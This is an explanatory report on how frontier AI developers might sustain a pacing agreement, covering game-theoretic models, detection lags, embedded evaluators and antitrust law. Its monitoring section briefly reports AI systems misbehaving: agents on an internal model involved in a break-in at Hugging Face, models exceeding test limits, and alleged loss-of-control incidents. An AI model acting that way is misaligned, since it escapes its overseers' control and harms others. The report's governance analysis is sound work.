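Fear of disaster might hold an agreement together without penalties. If every party knew exactly how much restraint would prevent a disaster, none would want to cause it by leaving. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that cooperation in their experiment was almost certain when participants knew the threshold for disaster. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not change this, but cooperation collapsed when participants were unsure where the threshold lay.

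In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg later tested how much uncertainty it takes. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe the design in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Players in groups of ten could each contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 apiece and up to ten more at €1 apiece. Every contributed chip earned each player in the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. Before contributing, players could announce nonbinding proposals and pledges.

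When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, the group would just reach it if each player contributed 15. A player who then left out one expensive chip would save €1 but lose €15.05. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowered the chance of disaster by only about 1 percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to the player, or €0.20 including the ordinary return, so an expensive chip was not worth its €1 price. The table gives the same calculation for the other ranges, with the results from ten groups in each.

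| Threshold | Value to a player of one more chip | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if the group needs it | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | about €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | about €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | about €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | about €0.20 | 0% |

Groups succeeded only when the range was narrowest or the threshold was certain, which were also the only conditions in which an expensive chip was worth its price. More than half the groups facing the narrowest range still failed.

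Those players decided only once, but Hurlstone and colleagues ran a ten-round version with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 per round. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90 percent of what they had left. The threshold was $120 for some groups and a random amount between $0 and $240 for others. Halfway through, some groups with an uncertain threshold received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

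Ninety percent of the groups with a certain threshold contributed at least $120, compared with 30 percent of those with an uncertain threshold. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 raised that share to only 40 percent, while one that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 raised it to 70 percent. With ten groups in each condition, the difference between 70 and 30 percent is not statistically significant, although contributions were significantly higher after the narrower warning. Only 20 percent of the groups that received the narrower warning contributed the $132 that would have made them safe, or $22 per player.

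AI developers are probably in the uncertain condition, since nobody can say at what level of capability a disaster becomes likely. The experiments suggest that better risk research may change little until it considerably narrows the range of possible levels. In Science 2.0's account of the 2012 experiment, Barrett recommends that negotiators turn to trade restrictions or technology standards instead. Developers could also agree on a capability limit of their own, as Pachocki proposes. They would then know the limit, but exceeding it might not cause a disaster, so the agreement would have to penalize those who did.

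### Open-weight and Chinese developers

The most obvious outsiders to an agreement among the leading US companies are developers of open-weight models, many of them in China. These developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run and modify them. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports an estimate by Mozilla, published in September 2026, that such models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

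A lead that short limits how long the members can wait. If the outsiders kept advancing at the same speed, one waiting period of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes, would use up roughly half to three quarters of the lead, and two would use up nearly all of it or more. The outsiders might slow down too if they depend on the leaders' discoveries. In Gan's model, two labs slow down somewhat when the third holds back, but they still gain at its expense.

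Outsiders may also distrust an invitation to join because they suspect that the leading developers want to protect their market, even if those developers are sincere about the risk. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London who studies Chinese AI governance, told Tom's Hardware that the American companies' calls for pacing came at a suspicious time, when cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them. She thinks the companies are worried about both safety and their commercial position. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

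Outsiders may still work on safety. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has set up a team to study the risks of more capable models. In the six-developer example, outsiders also put some effort into safety, but only as much as benefits them individually.

A national law can keep developers in a group that some would leave if membership were voluntary. Suppose US law binds four of the six developers, and the other two are abroad. Each of the four gets 10, compared with 5.5 without the law, and the other two get 17.5 each. The law leaves the four better off unless the outsiders take sales worth more than 4.5 from each of them.

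The four might then invite the other two to join only if both do. Each would get 18 by accepting and 17.5 by refusing. The condition is fairly believable, because neither would want to join alone and get 13.5. But if one refused, the four could gain by paying the other to join anyway, and the one that refused would then get 25.5. After joining, each could also get 25.5 by leaving, so their own governments would have to bind them to stay.

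### Ways to enlarge the membership

**Benefits for members only.** To keep all six developers in a voluntary agreement, each must receive a members-only benefit worth at least 7.5, the difference between 25.5 and 18. Keeping five requires a benefit of at least 4 each, and keeping four requires at least 1.5. The benefit could be computing power, government contracts or access to joint research, as long as outsiders can't obtain it. Published safety research doesn't qualify because outsiders can use it too. Any benefit that speeds up development would undo part of what the agreement achieves.

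If some developers cannot leave, they can pay others to join. In the last example, the four could pay 3.75 each to give the two outsiders 7.5 each. The four would then get 14.25 each instead of 10, and the two new members would get 25.5 each, as much as either could get by being the only outsider. But if the four were free to leave, they would rather be outsiders too.

**Penalties on outsiders.** A penalty of 7.5 for staying out works as well as a benefit of 7.5 for joining, and no one bears it if everyone joins. But trade restrictions also hurt members. Suppose a trade ban between two developers reduces each one's payoff by 1.5. A developer that left an agreement of six would lose five partners, and the loss of 7.5 would cancel its gain from leaving. But if only three of the six had joined, each member would lose 4.5 to the ban and end up with 3, less than the 5.5 it would get with no agreement.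 The ban should therefore start only after enough developers have joined.

Members must also be willing to keep the ban going. If one developer has left and its return would raise the payoff of each of the other five by 4.5, a ban that lowers each of their payoffs by 1.5 is worthwhile only if it has at least a one in three chance of bringing that developer back. A country with its own chips and a large home market may not give in. Open-weight models are hard to keep out of a market, because customers can download them and run them on their own machines. A ban on rivals' products may also face antitrust objections.

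Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe a proposal by Trager and colleagues for an international organization that would certify states that meet its safety standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and the sharing of AI's benefits the most promising incentives.

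Asking less of each member can keep more of them in the agreement. Suppose each member supplies 1 unit of effort, plus 0.4 for every other member. With six members, each supplies 3 and gets 13.5. If one leaves, the other five supply 2.6 each and the leaver still gets 13.5, so it gains nothing by leaving. The agreement asks for only half the ideal effort, but it brings the six a total of 81, compared with 57 when three members do their utmost. This works only if the members stick to the formula after a departure. Each of the five would get 0.9 more if they all kept their effort at 3, but they would be much less tempted to do that than to ignore a clause that ends the whole agreement.

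Two or three important parties could agree first and invite others later. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, cite a joint announcement by the United States and China to reduce emissions, which many saw as an attempt to encourage less motivated countries before wider talks. In the six-developer example, however, outsiders gain more than members as an agreement grows, so an early deal may encourage others to wait unless it also offers them something for joining.

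**Conditional treaties.** Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require a pause only if tests revealed too much risk. It would cover models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Government AI safety institutes would test these models during development, and auditors would check the developers' security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to make sure its development paused.

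Such a treaty may attract parties that disagree about the danger, because sceptics expect to lose little by signing. If each party would lose 10 from a pause, a sceptic that sees a 10 percent chance of one expects to lose 1 by signing, while a party that sees a 60 percent chance expects to lose 6. But if the institutes order a pause, the sceptic loses the full 10 and is as tempted to leave as under an unconditional treaty. Parties may also dispute the tests, since the UK's institute has acknowledged that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

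The condition in this proposal concerns risk. Scholefield and colleagues believe the treaty must include the United States and China to be effective, but they do not propose a minimum-participation clause. A designer could add one that makes the duty to pause depend on both countries having joined. The computing threshold also affects membership, because a lower threshold covers more developers, each of which the treaty then has to keep from leaving. Earlier treaty proposals set the threshold anywhere from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

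**Brokered deals.** *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* proposes a voluntary broker that helps pairs of developers share computing power, data and research. Since such deals would speed up the race, the broker charges a fee equal to the extra harm it expects from the deal and spends the money on safety research. "Pigouvian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm others.

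For example, suppose a deal is worth a combined 20 to two developers, but arranging it themselves would cost 25. A broker arranges it for a fee of 12, so each developer gains 4. Next time, they could save 6 each by dealing directly, because they now know how to work together. But if the broker found out, it would exclude them from future deals. They would do better to keep paying the fee if they were sure the broker would catch them and each expected to gain 4 from each of at least two more deals.

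The scheme gives developers a reason to join without a government to compel them, but it doesn't require them to pace. The broker could add that requirement by serving only developers that pace. If the units were the same as in the six-developer example, two deals worth 4 each would total 8, more than the 7.5 needed to keep all six in.

It could also backfire, because some research meant to improve safety makes models more capable too. If too much of the broker's research does this, arranging more deals will not solve the problem and may speed up the race. According to the proposal, government programmes could also bypass the broker, and export controls would prevent most deals between American and Chinese developers. A broker might therefore bring together rivals within one country but would do little to bring in outsiders abroad.

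## Detecting a breach and answering it

A developer that joins an agreement and then races in secret benefits from the other members' restraint until they find out. Whether the agreement lasts therefore depends on the monitoring lag, the time it takes them to detect the breach. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how long that lag can be before the agreement fails.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

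In this model, each of two firms chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety work can support, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A firm is pacing when it moves along this threshold at speed *g* and racing when it moves at speed 1.

There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits arrives at a rate λ, called the hazard. A hazard of 0.8, for example, means a 55 percent chance of disaster within one unit of time. Until a disaster happens, firm 1 earns profits at the rate

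e<sup>α*A*<sub>1</sub> − β*A*<sub>2</sub></sup>

where *A*<sub>1</sub> is its own capability and *A*<sub>2</sub> is its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard grow with the distance above the threshold, but a constant hazard is enough to show the logic. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If a firm paces while its rival races, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. These two amounts separate three regimes:

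- **Hazard below (1 − *g*)(α − β): only racing lasts.** A firm that always races gets at least as much as in a joint race, because a slower rival only raises its profits. At this hazard, a joint race is worth more to the firms than pacing.
- **Hazard between the two cutoffs: either can last.** Both firms prefer joint pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race whatever happens.
- **Hazard above (1 − *g*)α: only pacing lasts.** Racing is so dangerous that a firm in front would rather pace for a while, even against a rival that keeps racing.

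At the lowest hazard levels, the firms in the model don't want a pacing agreement. The public might still want one, because the firms count only their own lost profits.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations uses α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. For each unit of initial profit, pacing forever is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)), or 0.4. A joint race with a hazard of λ = 0.8 is worth 1/(*r* − α + β + λ), or 0.357.

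In the middle regime, the threat of a new race can sustain pacing. Both firms pace until one stops, and then both race forever. If the rival notices at once, a firm that stops pacing gets 0.357 instead of 0.4. The threat is credible because, at any hazard below the upper cutoff, a firm does best by racing if its rival is racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in this range, permanent pacing is possible exactly when it is worth at least as much to each firm as a joint race.

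Whether a firm has reason to slow down depends on how its rival will respond. In one example, a firm with a small lead can slow down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both are permanently safe. If the rival will race regardless, the leader does slightly better by racing at once (a payoff of 0.345) than by waiting (0.340).

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8.

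### How long a breach can stay hidden

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays internal for a time *L* before the firm deploys it, and that its rival can't see it until then. A firm that starts racing can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival reacts. The rival then races too, but never closes the gap. With a constant hazard, the breach is worth

*B*(*L*) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*L*</sup> e<sup>−(*r* − α + β*g* + λ)*s*</sup> d*s* + e<sup>β(1 − *g*)*L*</sup> ∫<sub>*L*</sub><sup>∞</sup> e<sup>−(*r* − α + β + λ)*s*</sup> d*s*

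The integral up to *L* covers the time when the rival still paces. The other covers the race that follows, and the factor in front of it is the extra profit from the lead. Pacing can last only if *B*(*L*) is no more than the value of pacing, here 0.4. With the numbers above, the longest lag that satisfies this is

*L*\* = −ln(0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)) / (1.5 + λ)

| Hazard | Joint race | Breach with a lag of 0.1 | Breach with a lag of 0.5 | Longest tolerable lag |
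|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.402 | 0.444 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.373 | 0.410 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.360 | 0.395 | 0.61 |

These figures come from putting the example's numbers into Fudenberg and Koh's general formula; they do not give the figures themselves. At a hazard of 0.6, a firm gains from a breach if it can hide its new model for a tenth of a time unit, but at 0.9 hiding it for half a unit is not enough. A long lag in detection therefore turns the firms' stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

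If a time unit is a year, the longest tolerable lags are about 32, 127 and 222 days. But the discount rate would then be 3 a year, so the firms would value a profit a year away at only 5 percent of the same profit today. If a unit is five years, each lag is five times as long. The example therefore shows how strongly the tolerable lag depends on the hazard, but not how many days real developers have.

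The model assumes that both firms know the hazard. Real developers disagree about it, so the agreement has to hold for the one with the lowest estimate. If one developer believes the hazard is 0.9 and another believes it is 0.6, monitoring has to be fast enough to deter the second. A developer that puts the hazard below 0.5 would cheat even if others saw the breach at once, so it needs a separate penalty or payment. Faster safety research would also help. At a hazard of 0.6, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 roughly triples the longest tolerable lag, from 0.09 to 0.28.

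Above the upper cutoff, joint pacing can be an equilibrium however long the detection lag is. But racing together is also an equilibrium at every lag, so quick detection makes pacing possible without guaranteeing it. The parties still need an agreement to assure each other that they will pace.

In this version, hidden models neither earn money nor cause harm until they are deployed. The break-in at Hugging Face is a counterexample on harm, because about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal OpenAI research model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. A hidden model can also help build its successor, which would widen the developer's lead and make a breach more tempting. But a developer that risks a disaster before it can earn anything has more reason to hold back.

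Detection may also take an unpredictable amount of time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each permanently stop development, and that learn of each other's decision after a random delay. If news travels too slowly, both may race until disaster, because neither expects the other to respond to a stop in time. If news travels faster, both eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first.

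In that model, each firm also suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. At intermediate trust, better monitoring can at first do harm, because it makes waiting for proof that the rival has stopped better for a firm than stopping immediately. Only much faster monitoring makes immediate stopping stable again. The problem is less severe if a firm that stops can start again, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but a designer shouldn't assume that every small improvement in monitoring helps.

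### When several developers hide a breach

Both models have only two firms, so neither can test whether an agreement holds when two parties defect together and exclude a third. One result in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms. It limits how far development goes if firms see immediately when another firm stops, but it still assumes that each firm acts separately.

The three-developer example shows when a member of a pair gains from breaching the agreement. Suppose the payoffs are averages over the whole period that the developers care about, and an open race begins when a breach is discovered. Developer A gets 113.4 while it races unnoticed and 49 afterwards, compared with 70 from keeping the agreement. It gains if it can hide the breach for more than about a third of the period.

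Suppose B would notice the breach early, perhaps because it rents chips from the same supplier, but C would not. As in the vote on fines, A can afford to pay B for its help. Together they then get 151.2 while C is unaware and 98 once C finds out, compared with 140 if they keep the agreement, so they gain if C remains unaware for more than 79 percent of the period. A joint breach has to stay hidden for longer than a breach by A alone to be worthwhile, but it is also easier to hide, because A is paying the party best placed to expose it. Whether the breach is worthwhile therefore depends on how long it takes somebody outside the coalition to find out.

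Two developers might also split a forbidden project between them. If an agreement limits each company to 100 units of computing power per model, one could train a model with 80 units and pass it to the other to train with another 80. An evaluator with access to only one company might find nothing wrong. Evaluators at different companies therefore need permission to share findings, or a common body to report to.

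### Four ways to shorten the lag

| Method | What it reveals | Who learns it | How it can fail | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models, training and decisions | The evaluators, then readers of their reports | Narrow access, slow reports, ties to the company | Under way at Anthropic, limited pilots at OpenAI |
| Incident reporting | Accidents and escapes | Regulators, rivals or the public | The company misses or hides an incident | Developers publish some incidents |
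| Compute accounting | How much computing power goes to each use | An auditor or regulator | False labels, undeclared or rented chips | The White House accord sets no limit to check |
| Hardware guarantees | What registered chips have done | The parties that trust the hardware | Tampering, unregistered chips | A proposal as of April 2025 |

**Embedded evaluators.** Anthropic has given six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that they have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, and it can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR can say publicly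 whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Six people may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that large banks have teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's researchers to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. There are also few organizations to recruit from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that few outside groups can assess frontier models rigorously and that a lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare.

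An evaluator may also depend financially on the company it assesses. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

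OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, lists four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. The blogger thezvi describes the programme's limits in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that remain internal. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

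These assessments may make models safer, but a rival could not rely on them to learn whether OpenAI was pacing. METR might find nothing wrong with the run it examines while OpenAI exceeds an agreed limit in another.

Access to staff matters because employees may know about a breach that is missing from official records. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessor Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Assessors also can't read the company's internal messages. An employee who wants to tell assessors about a secret training run would therefore have to do so with the company's knowledge. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen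 these relationships.

Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a finding. Such a refusal could warn the other parties, so an agreement should specify in advance how they will respond to one. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

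Findings can arrive late even when evaluators have good access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days after that period ended. If the time unit in the example above is a year, that delay is twice the longest tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.6.

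Reviews of a company's own reports have the same problem. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its case about the risks of automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it does not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

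Every week, evaluators could send the other parties one of three short messages: the company is within the limit, it is not, or it did not allow a check. The full report could follow months later. The short messages would reveal few trade secrets, and the third would keep a company from gaining time by refusing access. Amodei proposes something similar for accidents, which evaluators would report as they happen.

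**Incident reporting.** In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond a test's intended limits. Such disclosures may be incomplete. According to ITPro, California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, has counted 80 incidents that he says show a loss of control.

An agreement that punishes reported incidents gives developers a reason to hide them. If a developer loses 10 units by reporting an incident, and one hidden incident in five comes to light, the penalty for hiding one must exceed 50 units to make reporting the better choice. Reports also show only that a company lost control of a model, which can happen to a developer that is pacing and may not happen to a careful one that is racing.

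**Compute accounting.** Amodei has suggested limits on the computing power used for training. An auditor could check them by counting a developer's chips and comparing their capacity with the use the developer reports. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and claims to use 60,000 to serve customers. If the auditor can check that claim only to within 10 percent, 6,000 chips could be used for secret capability research.

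Those chips are 6 percent of the total, compared with 50 percent for racing labs in Gan's model and 0.06 percent under its common rule. The audit could therefore detect a full return to racing but would miss a developer using a hundred times the share that rule allows. A looser limit would be easier to check. Even exact accounts would not show how much progress a developer makes with each chip, and better training methods can produce more capable models with the same computing power.

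**Hardware guarantees.** *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes attaching a secure processor to each AI chip so that others can verify claims about what the chip has done or will do. Auditors could then rely less on trusting a company's records. But a state or company might compromise the processors in the factory, tamper with finished devices, or build a secret data centre from chips without secure processors.

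The proposal would test a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors test one device in a thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised device when there are 1,000, but only a 10 percent chance when there are 100. Secretly training a large model would take many compromised chips, but stealing a trained model might take only one.

Two groups of countries that distrust each other could each supply one of the two processors in a device, which would lock if the processors' outputs disagreed. Other countries could trust the device too, as long as the two groups didn't collude. According to the proposal, existing commercial designs would often not be secure enough for this purpose. Under the proposal, an international body would approve a design, supervise factories and keep a register of chips. An agreement signed in late 2026 would probably have to rely on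 people and records at first.

### When an alarm is false

Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance of breaching the agreement in any year. Monitoring detects 80 percent of breaches, but it also falsely flags 5 percent of honest developers each year. Over 1,000 years, monitoring one developer would produce on average 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so about three quarters of the alarms would be false.

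If six honest developers each face this 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 26 percent in a year and 60 percent in three years. If the agreed response to every alarm were an open race, the agreement would probably collapse within three years, even if no developer broke it.

The parties could respond only when two independent monitors both report a breach. This would reduce the chance of a false response over three years from 60 to about 4 percent, but it would also reduce the share of breaches detected from 80 to 64 percent. The chance of a false response would fall less if both monitors relied on the same misleading records.

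Confirming a breach also adds to the monitoring lag. If the parties can tolerate a lag of only 32 days, a 30-day inquiry uses up nearly all of it. They can avoid this by requiring the accused developer to pause the disputed training run during the inquiry. The pause stops the developer's lead from growing, and the others can compensate the developer if the alarm was false. As with fines, an outside adjudicator rather than a rival should order the pause.

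### Punishments that the injured parties will carry out

An endless race punishes developers that did nothing wrong. In the three-developer example, B and C would fall from 70 to 49 each because A cheated. All three would then want to forgive the breach and go back to pacing, and if A expects this, the threat of an endless race will do little to deter it.

Barrett's work on treaties raised the same difficulty, and Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin analysed it for repeated games in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989). They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a point where all the parties would prefer another course of play from the same equilibrium. The threat of an endless race fails this test because, once the race began, all the parties would prefer to return to cooperation.

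The remedy is a punishment that hurts the cheat and leaves the injured parties no worse off than pacing does. Suppose the three developers play the same game in every period, and ignore that a disaster would end it. A gains 43.4 by racing alone for one period. The agreement could then require A to pace for one period while B and C race. A would get 24 instead of 70, a loss of 46. B and C would get 72 each, so they would have no reason to waive the punishment.

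A would accept the penalty if it cared enough about the future. It would get 49 now by racing instead of 24, but it would still owe the penalty. For the penalty to deter the original breach, A must value the next period at least 94 percent as much as the current one. If A values it less than that, the penalty has to last longer.

Letting B and C race would create a 20 percent chance of disaster, so this punishment is still dangerous. The pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests a safer punishment. If a firm gets ahead, it holds back while its rival races to catch up, and then both pace. The danger depends only on the more capable firm, so the rival adds no danger by catching up. The rival also gains market share, which gives it a reason to carry out the punishment.

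When firms can see each other's capabilities immediately, this strategy supports pacing over the same range of hazards as the threat of an endless race. But it fails if the leader is too far above the safety threshold, because the leader would rather keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh don't show that catching up is enough punishment for a breach that stayed hidden for a while, and in the middle regime with a monitoring lag they rely on the threat of an endless race instead.

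A designer could therefore combine catching up with other penalties and increase them in steps:

1. **An alarm.** The accused developer pauses the disputed run while an independent team inspects it. The others keep pacing.
2. **A confirmed breach.** The developer holds back until the others have caught up, and loses access to shared computing power and research for a fixed time.
3. **A repeated breach, or a refusal to allow inspection.** The developer also forfeits its bond.
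4. **Continued defiance.** The others may exceed the limit for a fixed period, after which everyone returns to it unless they agree otherwise.

Paying the forfeited bond to the injured developers would give them a reason to insist on the penalty, but also a reason to make false accusations, so the adjudicator should decide this too. If several developers breach the agreement together, the penalties have to apply to all of them. Otherwise, one could take the blame while the others kept the lead and privately compensated it. A regulator may be better placed than rivals to order the pauses, since competition law may restrict companies from telling one another to slow down.

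## Competition law and the commitments made in 2026

Developers that order one another to pause are competitors deciding together how much each may produce, as members of a cartel do. US antitrust law makes no general exception for cartels with good intentions.

### How the law treats a promise to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", which courts interpret as covering only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements, including price fixing and agreements among rivals to limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause as a limit on output,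 because the developers would be promising not to develop and release products.

Even under the rule of reason, a safety defence might fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Developers who claimed that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

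Developers would have some replies. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about pauses triggered by a failed safety test, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the companies. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football, rather than condemning it automatically, because college sport can't exist without some joint rules. It still struck the limit down, and developers would be asking a court to accept a much broader claim.

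The legal risk also depends on the form of the agreement. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others with similar models pause too. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low because there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the risk is higher because one company's failed test can still hold back another's product. A formal pact among the developers is riskiest. The notifications, checks and penalties that make such a pact work also help a plaintiff prove that it exists.

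The legal risk depends partly on which game the developers are playing. In a stag hunt, each developer can decide on its own to pace its work, but a prisoner's dilemma requires penalties or payments that are hard to arrange without an agreement.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, protects some joint research, though the law firm Holland & Knight describes this protection as partial. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and if its members notify the government in time, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses rather than the usual triple damages. The act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' separate research, so it might cover a shared testing centre but probably not a limit on each developer's training runs.

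Whether developers face single or triple damages can decide whether they sign. Suppose joint pacing costs customers 40 in delayed products, while each of the three developers gains 21, as in the first example. Triple damages would be 120, or 40 per developer, so a 52.5 percent chance of losing in court would cancel the gain. With single damages, each developer would owe 13.3 and still be 7.7 better off even if it were certain to lose.

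An American exemption would not protect the companies elsewhere. The European Union's main treaty rule on cartels, Article 101, specifically names agreements that limit technical development. It allows exceptions for agreements that promote progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit.

### The class action

On 18 September 2026, four people who subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the companies made this agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed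 with him. They also cite the July "Pacing the Frontier" statement as an earlier step. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

Plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest one, and similar behaviour by several companies is not enough alone. The public replies to Amodei were vague. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Altman endorsed pacing and promised independent evaluators, but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the full plan.

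Contacts between the companies might help the plaintiffs more. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. A court would want to know what the companies discussed, even though joint work on risks is not an agreement about speed.

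A public offer can cause legal trouble even if nobody accepts it. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law with the Department of Justice, settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts. The FTC alleged that Valassis had used a call with investors to invite its rival to end a price war. Anthropic's offer to slow down if others do is about safety rather than prices, but it is also a public offer to competitors.

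### Guidance, exemptions and legal duties

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work on public confidence in safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

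Officials were mostly sceptical. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern and said in mid-September that none had asked. Jonathan Kanter, who once held Woodward's job, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

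Woodward said the administration might update the 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks. That guidance covers technical matters, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, and could be a good model for sharing incident reports and weaknesses in AI models. But as Mondaq notes, it doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate their pace or release dates, as a pacing agreement would require.

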